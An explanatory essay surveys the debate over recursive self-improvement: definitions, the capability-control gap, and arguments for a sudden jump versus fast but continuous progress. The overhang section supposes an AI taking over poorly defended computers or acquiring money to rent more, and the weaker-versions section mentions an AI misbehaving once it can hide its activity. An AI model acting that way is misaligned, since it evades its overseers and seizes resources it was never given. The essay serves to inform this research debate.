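# Could AI that improves itself make a sudden leap beyond human understanding and oversight?

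## What counts as self-modification and what counts as a jump

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, each of which adds to the capacity to produce the next. The idea goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), takes this passage as a starting point.

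Much of the later dispute is about whether that adverb is justified. Good's reasoning makes a first step plausible. As Ord spells out, an explosion also requires the step to repeat, so that one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building its successor. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't specify how big the steps are, how long each takes or whether they shrink.

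The usual short quotation also makes Good sound more optimistic than he was. In a fuller version on the reading site Bookmate, he says the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the article's abstract, he declined to guess what principles such machines would use to design their successors.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) came later. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who used it from 2001, with popularizing the phrase and plausibly coining it. The original sense was narrow. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) reserved the term for an AI that redesigns its own thinking procedures, such as the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve memories. He objected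 to stretching it to cover humanity's invention of farming, which fed more inventors. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applies the term in its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Ord uses the term much more widely, including for cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The wide sense is safer to reason with because it doesn't assume how large or fast the effect will be.

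### What an AI system can change

Today's AI agents have two main parts. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and the control loop that determines when to call the model again.

Some improvements change neither part. A model that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one has improved the answer, but it starts the next task unchanged. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, separates this kind of revision from changes that persist. Strictly speaking, only persistent changes count as self-modification. An AI system modifies itself when it changes its own code, prompts, tools, training data or weights, or does the work that produces its successor.

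An AI agent can modify itself most quickly by changing its scaffold, the instructions and tools that surround the model. It might rewrite its instructions or write a better tool for editing files, then keep the new version if it passes more test tasks than the old one. The edit takes minutes, and the testing takes perhaps hours.

Training data takes longer to improve a model. In STaR, a method Liu and colleagues describe, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a filter selects the useful attempts, and those attempts become data for further training. In another method, Absolute Zero, the model also invents the problems and checks the answers by running code. Generating a batch takes hours or days, but the data has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

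That training changes the weights. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, can take hours for a small model and weeks for a large one. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, improved its reasoning through further training that rewarded successful answers. Release dates give a rough idea of how often a leading laboratory produces new models, though they also depend on testing and commercial timing. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, five successive Claude Opus models came out between November 2025 and July 2026, six to ten weeks apart.

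An AI can also work on the training code or the architecture (the network's basic design). Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The rewriting is fast, but the benefit arrives with the next model someone trains, and a full training run for a large model can last months.

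Chips are the slowest part to improve, because a better design has to go through a factory and into a data centre before any model runs on it, which usually takes years. Ord points out that in 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had already modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power.

Slower changes tend to have wider effects. A better prompt helps one agent, faster training code helps every model a laboratory trains with it, and a better chip helps everyone who can buy it. Researchers call the time taken by one cycle of improvement the generation time, and Ord argues that it limits how explosive the process can become.

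A single program that rewrites itself, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 picture, is only a special case of self-improvement. In a laboratory, the system doing the improving is usually different from the one being improved. For example, a Claude model writes training code, and engineers and other Claude models run it to produce a new network with new weights, leaving the old one unchanged. The "self" in self-improvement is then a line of models, together with the people and machines that produce them.

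Self-rewriting need not be recursive either. Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If it optimises its own code, it speeds up once, perhaps by 50 per cent, and then has nothing left to improve, because it is faster but no better at finding optimisations. Liu and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, which can get better at their tasks while the method that improves them stays fixed. Evidence that models keep getting better at making models is therefore stronger evidence of recursive self-improvement than evidence that they keep improving in general.

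### Feedback, automation, acceleration and explosion

Cunningham and colleagues based their analysis on terms other than "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) because they found that writers used it too inconsistently. They separate four ideas that people often treat as one.

A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output is later used as an input. Engineers design chips on computers that contain earlier chips, so computing has had such a loop for decades. AI has one too, but we can predict very little about the future from that fact alone.

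Full automation of AI research is a much stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues define its technical side, automatability, as the point where AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers for the same cost. A laboratory could reach that point and still employ people because regulation requires it or organisations change slowly.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up while human labour and computing power stay fixed. In practice, both have grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A laboratory with three times the chips should make faster progress even if its AI contributes nothing to research, so accelerating progress alone does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

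An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven AI research makes capabilities rise at a rapidly increasing rate. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. "Singular growth" is a clearer name for this, and it is a property of equations. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally; people usually believe the equations would stop matching reality before that point.

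The four need not happen in order, and one need not lead to the next, though Good's argument moves straight from the second to the fourth. A laboratory staffed entirely by AI researchers would still slow down if each discovery made the next one sufficiently harder to find. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, with people choosing the research directions and AI doing enough of the other work.

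The dispute over which of these will happen uses a handful of quantities:

- Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold by 2026.
- Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory with four times the computing power and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.
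- Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of human researchers. With an uplift of two, a team does in one week what would otherwise take it two.
- An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input.
- The returns ratio, r, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research input doubles.

Much of the argument depends on the last of these. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets those chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. If that doubled workforce then more than doubles efficiency again (r above 1), each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas if r is below 1, each takes longer.

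### A fast rise and a jump

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The introductory site AISafety.info describes a hard takeoff as quick and sudden and a soft one as gradual, and says writers also contrast fast with slow and discontinuous with continuous. A takeoff can be fast without being sudden. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted a "slow takeoff" that still ends in extremely rapid growth; by "slow" he meant without sudden leaps. A leap also doesn't require recursive self-improvement. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that people improving AI in ordinary ways may produce sufficiently large leaps before recursive self-improvement gets going.

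A discontinuity, or jump, is a single step well above the previous trend, and is most naturally measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose an index of AI capability has gained 10 points a year for a long time, and a laboratory then releases a model that scores 27 points above the trend for that date. Dividing 27 by 10 gives a jump of 2.7 years, which means the model arrived 2.7 years earlier than the trend would have suggested.

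If no single release stands out, but the pace rises to 20 points a year and stays there, progress has accelerated without a jump. After 2.7 years the index is 27 points above the old line, as in the first case. But if laboratories release a model every two months, the rise is spread over sixteen models, each adding about 3 points where earlier ones added a little under 2, and people have a chance to notice the faster pace at each release.

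Measuring a jump in years of progress avoids having to decide what a point on the index is worth, but the result still depends on the trend line fitted to past data. The distinction between a jump and steady progress is also less reassuring when progress is fast enough. If the index had gradually reached a steady rate of 200 points a year, a model released on the two-month schedule would add 33 points, which is more than the entire jump in the example but exactly on trend. Ord lists larger steps between releases among the dangers of RSI, because they remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

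One of two measures that recur in the evidence is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to Anthropic, time horizons rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for general capability. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). It acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies a model's capabilities.

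Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the ECI before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis found that since September 2024 the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best other models. Epoch AI describes the rise since then as linear. Progress on this index therefore moved to a faster pace but has not kept speeding up.

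### Outrunning comprehension and oversight

People can stay in control during a fast rise in AI capability, and also after a jump if the laboratory keeps the new model isolated until it has finished testing. Whether AI outruns human understanding and oversight depends on how quickly the systems change compared with how quickly people can check them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls the difference the capability-control gap. It is the gap between the consequential things AI systems can do and the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The paper notes that neither side of the gap has an agreed unit of measurement. It also notes that a widening gap may not be dangerous if existing safeguards have margin to spare, while a constant gap may already be unsafe.

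Suppose one team needs six weeks to examine a new system thoroughly. If successors arrive every ten weeks, the team can examine them all. If they arrive every three weeks, about seventeen arrive in a year and the team can examine only eight. About half then go unexamined, even though no jump has occurred and each system may be only slightly better than the one before. More teams or faster methods of checking would help, so the speed of examination deserves as much attention as the speed of improvement.

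Anthropic expects a version of this in its own work, with human review becoming the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company can then wait for the reviewers, which slows the loop, or keep up the speed by letting code through with less human review. Scientific American reported that, in the same essay, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up".

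Comprehension also differs from oversight. Comprehension means knowing how a system works and why it does what it does, while oversight means being able to notice bad behaviour and stop it. People can have some oversight of a system they don't understand, just as a train passenger who knows nothing about engines can still pull the emergency brake. But the less they understand the system, the more their oversight depends on its failures being visible from outside.

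Informed people hold three broad positions on where the feedback leads. In Yudkowsky's classic view, AI will at some point become able to do AI theory itself and then leap far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. Christiano and others expect progress to become extremely fast, perhaps explosive, but to get there through a series of weaker systems that visibly change the world first. Others expect the feedback to stay weak or die out because AI won't add research capacity fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find, or for shortages of computing power and human judgement.

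## The case that self-improvement produces a sudden jump

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the argument for a sudden jump in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson expected AI to speed up growth across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected a single system to pull ahead. Writers on the subject call a sudden jump "FOOM", perhaps after the sound of a substance expanding in an instant, as AISafety.info suggests.

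Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) described a typical scenario in which a company, university, hedge fund or government builds an AI that begins a series of self-improvements that doesn't level off. Yudkowsky left open how long this would take, from seconds to years. The scenario assumes that the AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors did, using computing power it already has or can quickly rent, because new chip factories would take too long to build. It also assumes that the AI can keep reinvesting its gains until it far surpasses people at solving problems.

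### Effort divided by resistance

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, gave the argument a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people put 100 units of effort a year into a system with a recalcitrance of 20, its intelligence rises by 5 points a year. If the system becomes good enough to add 100 units of its own, it gains 10 points a year, and each further gain raises its contribution again.

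Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the stage at which much of the effort to improve an AI comes from the AI itself. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter, he expected effort to rise even before this stage, because a human-level system would attract money and attention. He also expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, to fall, and concluded that a fast or medium-speed takeoff was likely.

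The formula is hard to use because nobody has measured either effort or recalcitrance. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion pointed out that effort increases on many kinds of projects without any of them outgrowing the rest of the world, and complained that Bostrom's chapter doesn't indicate how far effort would have to rise or where the crossover lies. The formula also gives a smooth curve as long as effort and recalcitrance change smoothly. A jump requires effort to rise sharply, or recalcitrance to fall sharply, within about one generation of models.

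There are five main proposals for how self-improvement could produce a sudden jump. Most of them appear in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by the research group AI Impacts. It covers eleven arguments for a jump around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. AI Impacts found none of the eleven convincing, but it considers the question open.

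### Rewriting the improver

*Hard Takeoff*, one of Yudkowsky's posts from the 2008 debate, starts with two processes in which the improver stayed much the same. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains by the same blind method throughout, at a steady or slightly rising rate. Human brains then worked on a growing stock of knowledge, and technology grew roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that rewrites its own thinking procedures differs from both because each improvement also makes it better at finding the next one.

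He compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If $100 earns $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the interest totals $500 after fifty years. If the owner reinvests it continuously at the same rate, the $100 grows to about $14,800. In symbols, the first case is y = mt, and the second is dy/dt = my, whose solution is an exponential.

Compound growth is still smooth, so Yudkowsky needs a further premise to explain a sudden jump. He argues that when several improving processes feed one another, progress either stalls because the improvements don't produce enough further improvements, or accelerates too fast for people to follow. Growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thinks is unlikely.

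A commenter under the post called this a false dichotomy, because the growth rate m can take any value and nothing in the equation separates slow from fast. Yudkowsky replied that the speeds people would find manageable are a narrow band among all possible speeds, so an AI will probably be either too slow to matter or too fast to follow. Another commenter answered that the AI's early speed isn't random, since people do the early work and build the parts. This is a good reply, at least for the first years, and it fits today's laboratories, where people and models work together on the next model.

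Self-improvement can run away only if there is something left to improve. Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns on intelligence don't quickly diminish comes from human evolution. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same thinking on 19 per cent, and extra thinking had been worth little, natural selection would have kept the saving and brains would have shrunk. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better neural algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total. Yudkowsky concedes that the fossils give very little evidence of how large the returns were.

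He also thinks intelligence can go well above the human level. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and we write programs with brains that evolved for different work.

The usual objection is that software improvements run out. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a program that is 25 per cent efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Programmers get their biggest gains from choosing the right general method and smaller ones from each later refinement. In *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)*, Pfau argues that an AI with access to its own network still wouldn't know what to change, just as a person with perfect surgical tools wouldn't know which neurons to rewire to become a better physicist. The AI would have to search a vast number of possible changes for ones that helped,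 much as ordinary training already does, so Pfau expects only an incremental gain.

Yudkowsky answers the first difficulty by arguing that a better method can change how returns scale. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked by searching possible moves. Such programs usually have to multiply their computing power for each equal gain in strength, while people who study chess seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the hours they spend. People do better because they learn regularities in the game. Yudkowsky therefore expects the sharpest jump when an AI can do AI theory, by which he means it can rewrite the standard AI textbook as well as its own source code.

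That makes a large gain possible, but it doesn't show that the gain would come in one step. Pfau's search problem also remains, because even a good theorist has to find the better algorithm.

### Crossing a threshold

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago on December 2, 1942. A burst of neutrons in a reactor grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in steps, and after each step but the last, the neutron count rose and then leveled off. After the last step, k was 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

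The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. The immediate neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, so the reaction needed the late ones to keep going. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. An increase in k of well under one per cent would therefore have made the reaction too fast for people to control by hand.

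For AI, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement brings. If k is 0.5, one unit brings half a unit in the next round, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 units including the first. The total is 10 units if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99, and it has no limit if k is 1 or more. With k at 1.1, the gain per round doubles about every seven rounds. If a round means training a new model and takes two months, the doubling takes a little over a year. If a round means rewriting some code and takes an hour, the doubling takes about seven hours.

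Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out, perhaps because each further gain of the same size takes exponentially more work. If k is just above 1, AI grows much as the world economy has, with many contributors and no single system far ahead. A hard takeoff requires k to be well above 1 from the fast loops alone, without counting new chip factories, which correspond to the late neutrons.

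Yudkowsky says he uses uranium to introduce the idea, not to argue by analogy. It is still fair to ask how strong the feedback is. A common reply to him in 2008 was that chip design was already recursive, because engineers do it on computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he proposed a test. How much would development of the next generation of chips slow down if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, and how much would it speed up if they had sealed machines from 2018? If the answer is "not much", the loop exists but has little effect.

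AI Impacts objects that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough, for long enough, to dominate anything. It also notes that an intelligence explosion wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. The numbers above support this, since moving k from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the next round's gain by about two per cent, and the two paths look very different only after many rounds. There might also be some warning. Fermi's neutron count settled at higher levels as k approached 1, and an AI laboratory near the threshold should similarly find that each improvement sets off a longer run of further ones.

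Yudkowsky replies that someone could push k past 1 quickly by adding computing power, as Fermi's team did by adding uranium. His second reply is that Fermi had a theory, from which he had calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Nobody can do that calculation for AI, so even if every past gain had levelled off, that would be poor evidence that the next one will. This second reply is a convincing argument that AI progress could surprise people, but it doesn't show that the progress would be sudden, because smooth progress can surprise people too.

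No one knows how capable an AI must be for self-improvement to produce a sudden jump. I. J. Good set the threshold at a machine that surpasses the cleverest people at everything, which Yudkowsky thinks is far higher than necessary. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, by acting on an enormous number of organisms. Computer scientists understand much more but try far fewer designs. An AI with less insight than a scientist might be enough if it could make many more attempts.

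Researchers keep building systems that combine insight and brute force in new ways, and by 2013 none had set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky therefore gave the next one much less than an even chance of doing so, but thought it much more likely that one eventually would. He mentions Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate chances when little is known. After 18 failures, for example, the rule puts the chance of success at 5 per cent for the next attempt and 49 per cent for at least one of the next 18. These figures illustrate his reasoning and aren't a forecast, since the rule assumes almost no prior knowledge.

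A technology's consequences can also have thresholds. Boats may improve gradually, but the small improvement that first lets one reach the next island matters a great deal. AI Impacts answers that if a gun that fired at 500 metres a second were a hundred times as useful as a slightly slower one, manufacturers would spend heavily to build the faster gun early. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so buyers wouldn't get a sudden leap in value for money. AI Impacts is unsure how well history supports this argument. It cites nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

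### Removing the last human step

A third argument for a jump relies only on arithmetic. If AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time, the remaining work takes 1 − f of the original time, so the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

If a research project takes people 100 days and AI then does 90 per cent of the work instantly, people need only 10 days and the project runs ten times as fast. If AI does 99 per cent, people need one day and the project runs a hundred times as fast. Going from 90 to 99 per cent therefore adds far more speed than going from zero to 90.

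The result is less extreme if AI takes some time to do its share of the work. The right-hand column below shows the result if it works fifty times as fast as people.

| Share of work done by AI | Speed-up if AI's time is negligible | Speed-up if AI is 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 34 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 48 |
| 100% | no limit | 50 |

On this more realistic assumption, going from 99 per cent to full automation increases the speed by about 50 per cent. The limit is then the speed of the AI's own work, including any experiments and training it has to wait for.

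The main objection to this mechanism is that AI's share of the work rises gradually. When AI takes over a task, the people who used to do it move to the tasks that remain, so the laboratory speeds up long before the last human step disappears. Suppose the human share halves every six months, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25. If AI's tasks take negligible time, the laboratory goes from 10 times its original speed to 20, 40 and then 80 times. This acceleration is very rapid, but the pace only doubles every six months.

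AI Impacts adds that matching "human level" isn't a single event, because people differ in skill and the gap between person and machine varies by task. It also considers the more careful argument that a system can replace a person completely only once it is good enough at the person's hardest task, and by then it may be far better at the others. For instance, the first fully self-driving cars might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people usually use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers do when a computer plans their route.

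But AI Impacts admits an exception. A computer can't give a human driver its speed while the human still has to steer. Research may have the same problem. Suppose a model can design an experiment in a minute, but a person takes a day to decide whether to run it. The model's speed helps little until the laboratory lets it make that decision too, which the laboratory could do in an afternoon. If the decision was the main delay, the work would speed up abruptly.

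If AI progress ran at a hundred times its old pace, even a monthly release would bring more than eight years of progress at the old rate, so it would look like a jump. Small leads over competitors would also grow. Yudkowsky imagines a leading project that is seven days ahead when its progress takes off. At that pace, a week's lead equals almost two years of progress at the old rate. The gap is much smaller if rivals are speeding up in the same way or the leader's discoveries spread quickly.

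### Unused computing power and knowledge

An overhang is a stock of existing resources that current AI can't use well or hasn't yet obtained. People who expect a sudden jump claim that a new system could exploit it all at once.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns enough money to rent more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. Every later improvement to its code runs on all those machines, so each one does more to speed up the next. For comparison, he notes that our ancestors' brains took around five million years to grow about fivefold.

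Speed could be another overhang. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while a processor in 2008 ran two billion cycles a second. If computers were already fast enough for high-grade thinking and lacked only the right algorithm, discovering it would immediately let such thinking run at computer speed. Yudkowsky also suspected that people make poor use of the experimental data they have already collected, so an AI that analyzed it better might find new results in it.

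AI Impacts considers a related argument about copies. Finding a good AI design takes much more computing than training one system, and training takes much more than running it, so a laboratory that succeeds should already have enough computers to run a huge number of copies of the system. The objection is that those computers would already be running something almost as good. Similarly, a new audio player can spread to millions of machines in a day, but most of them already had a slightly worse one. Copying can amplify a jump that has another cause, but it's hard to see how copying could cause the jump itself.

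A similar objection applies to the rest of the overhang. If more hardware is a cheap way to improve AI, developers will probably have bought it long before AI reaches the human level. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why a system would learn to read at a human level without already having read most of the internet. Language models later developed much as the question implied, since their training begins with enormous amounts of text.

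Another participant tried to defend the overhang by suggesting that perhaps weaker systems can't use the resources at all, and the ability to use them arrives suddenly. The participant conceded that this sudden ability would then need explaining. Alternatively, a capable AI could earn or steal resources that its makers lacked. That might matter for a small project with little money, but a large, well-funded one would gain much less. The overhang of unused evidence in old data seems harder to rule out, because using it may require more ability than any earlier system had.

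### A missing ingredient

A sudden jump in ability might come from adding a single missing part. Yudkowsky gives the example of chimpanzees, which he notes share 95 per cent of our DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy. Yet only humans have been to the Moon. Perhaps general intelligence becomes far more powerful once the last part is in place. If so, AI researchers might turn a moderately good design into an extraordinary one with a few final changes.

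In 2008 he called this only a light suggestion. The two lineages separated long enough ago that the difference could be the sum of many small changes. He also saw that evolution can't literally have left one gear out of an otherwise complete machine, since each intermediate animal had to survive.

AI Impacts raises two further problems. First, the step from earlier hominids to humans may not have been unusually large in what evolution selected for, which was survival and success among other animals, not spaceflight or mathematics. Second, much of the human advantage may belong to groups. Once people had language, they could build on one another's discoveries, which a chimpanzee can't do however clever it is. Hanson concluded that the gain from accumulating culture came only once.

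In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky takes the point about culture seriously and considers several rounds of argument. Humans may have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. AI systems could copy whole skills from one another, which people can't do, so they might have much further to go. One objection is that the first small amount of sharing may have brought most of the benefit. Yudkowsky replies that printing seems to have done more for civilisation than speech or writing had, which would be odd if most of the gain came at the start. Neither side has numbers, and he leaves the question open.

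In a more abstract version of the argument, intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. If that algorithm is also valuable, someone might find it in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple and valuable things, yet large jumps in technology are rare.

The most striking example from AI itself is Go. In 2017 the laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky recounts in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it became superhuman after three days of self-play and was the strongest version of AlphaGo yet. It was also simpler than the earlier version, with one neural network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human.

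Yudkowsky thought this counted against Hanson's view that AI would need many specialised parts and much accumulated human knowledge, because DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go theory and got a better player. He wrote that most of his 2008 argument had been about self-improvement, but that Go showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

AlphaGo Zero did generate its own training data. But people had redesigned and simplified its learning method, and getting better at Go didn't make it any better at designing Go programs.

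Go also has clear rules and a definite winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result. Running a company or choosing a research direction is much harder to learn this way. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Go is a closed system but points out that people still needed centuries to master it. Christiano has argued that jumps are smaller in competitive industries, and Go wasn't one. AI Impacts looked at the later program AlphaZero but hadn't checked whether it was a jump on a measure that anyone had been working hard to improve. Even if it was, one case among many areas of AI progress would be only modest evidence about the next.

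### Leaps that people make

The success of large neural networks moved Yudkowsky further in the same direction. He has since said that he was unpleasantly surprised by how simple a general system's architecture can be, and by how fast such systems improve with more computing power. He can now imagine people scaling up a system to somewhat above the human level without recursive self-improvement. He also finds it more plausible than before that AI could spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence. His later view still allows for large leaps, but also for a pause in which people might study the systems they have.

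In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger explain how their colleague's earlier picture of self-improvement arose. In 2003 no approach to AI worked very well, so it was reasonable to think that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone with that understanding could then write a small, clean program, or "seed AI", and leave it to improve itself. Deep learning instead produced large, opaque networks. Such a network might become extremely dangerous while still too messy to redesign its own workings. Even so, Soares and Bensinger see a decent chance that self-improvement will be important early on.

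They also say that the emphasis on self-improvement around 2008 was meant to answer people who doubted that AI could ever greatly exceed humans. A commenter on their post disputes this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they worked, had planned to build a seed AI itself when it was called the Singularity Institute. The commenter concludes that self-improvement was central to what its members expected to happen, as well as a way to win an argument.

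In *Foom Update*, Hanson observed that the impressive new systems of the time had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". That is less true now that laboratories use models to speed up the code that trains other models.

Only some of the five mechanisms depend on this kind of work. Rewriting the improver requires self-modification by definition. Crossing a threshold and removing the last human step require it only in the broad sense that AI helps to produce its successor. An overhang or a missing ingredient doesn't require it in either sense, because engineers could find the better algorithm themselves and run it in a data centre they already have. AISafety.info describes one such possibility, Soares's "sharp left turn", in which an AI quickly learns to apply its abilities across many new fields, as humans did when they used brains that evolved for other purposes to do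 physics. If experiments showed that agents soon run out of ways to rewrite themselves, the first mechanism would look much weaker, but a sharp left turn would be no less likely.

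## The case that progress will be very fast but continuous

The best-known argument against a sudden jump comes from Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". His main disagreement with Yudkowsky was that he expected weaker systems to change the world radically before anyone built extremely powerful AI. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky said he expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

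### Weaker versions come first

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so somebody usually builds it first. The second is that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. Together they imply that before anyone has an AI that is great at improving itself, somebody will have one that is mediocre at it, and research will already have sped up somewhat.

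Christiano argued that competition for profit would keep the stages of AI progress close together. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

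Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first, but says they may come only a month or even an hour earlier. He also doubts that a precursor with 95 per cent of the ideas has even 10 per cent of the effect. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Incentives can also change suddenly. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have good reason to behave, but might misbehave once it could hide everything.

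He is right that the argument gives the order of events but not their timing. But the mediocre stage has already lasted much longer than a month. Claude models could speed up training code in Anthropic's tests in May 2025, and people were still running the laboratory more than a year later.

Christiano also proposed counting a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI's output adds to human output and triples every year. If people produce 1 unit, the total first doubles within a year when AI's output grows from 1 unit to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI produced almost nothing and the total was about 1. With a little human growth, the total had already doubled over those four years,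 so the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI's output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. No four-year doubling would come before it, so the takeoff would count as fast even though AI's output grew smoothly. The test therefore measures speed as much as smoothness.

### If one laboratory is far ahead

The argument from profit works only if several organisations are trying to build powerful AI and can pay for it. According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that argues against a fast takeoff, two or perhaps three laboratories are consolidating into an oligopoly with access to the best models. That may be enough, because each laboratory loses customers if it holds back a useful system while a rival sells one.

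Only part of the argument would hold if one laboratory were far ahead. Its engineers would still have to build weaker systems before stronger ones, so they would see capability rise gradually unless they found a missing ingredient. But no competitor would be pushing them to release each improved system. If the laboratory's research ran at four times the old pace and it released nothing for six months, its next model would bring two years of progress at the old rate. Customers, rivals and governments would see a sudden jump, even though the laboratory's own staff had seen steady progress. Secrecy would have the same effect, even with a smaller lead.

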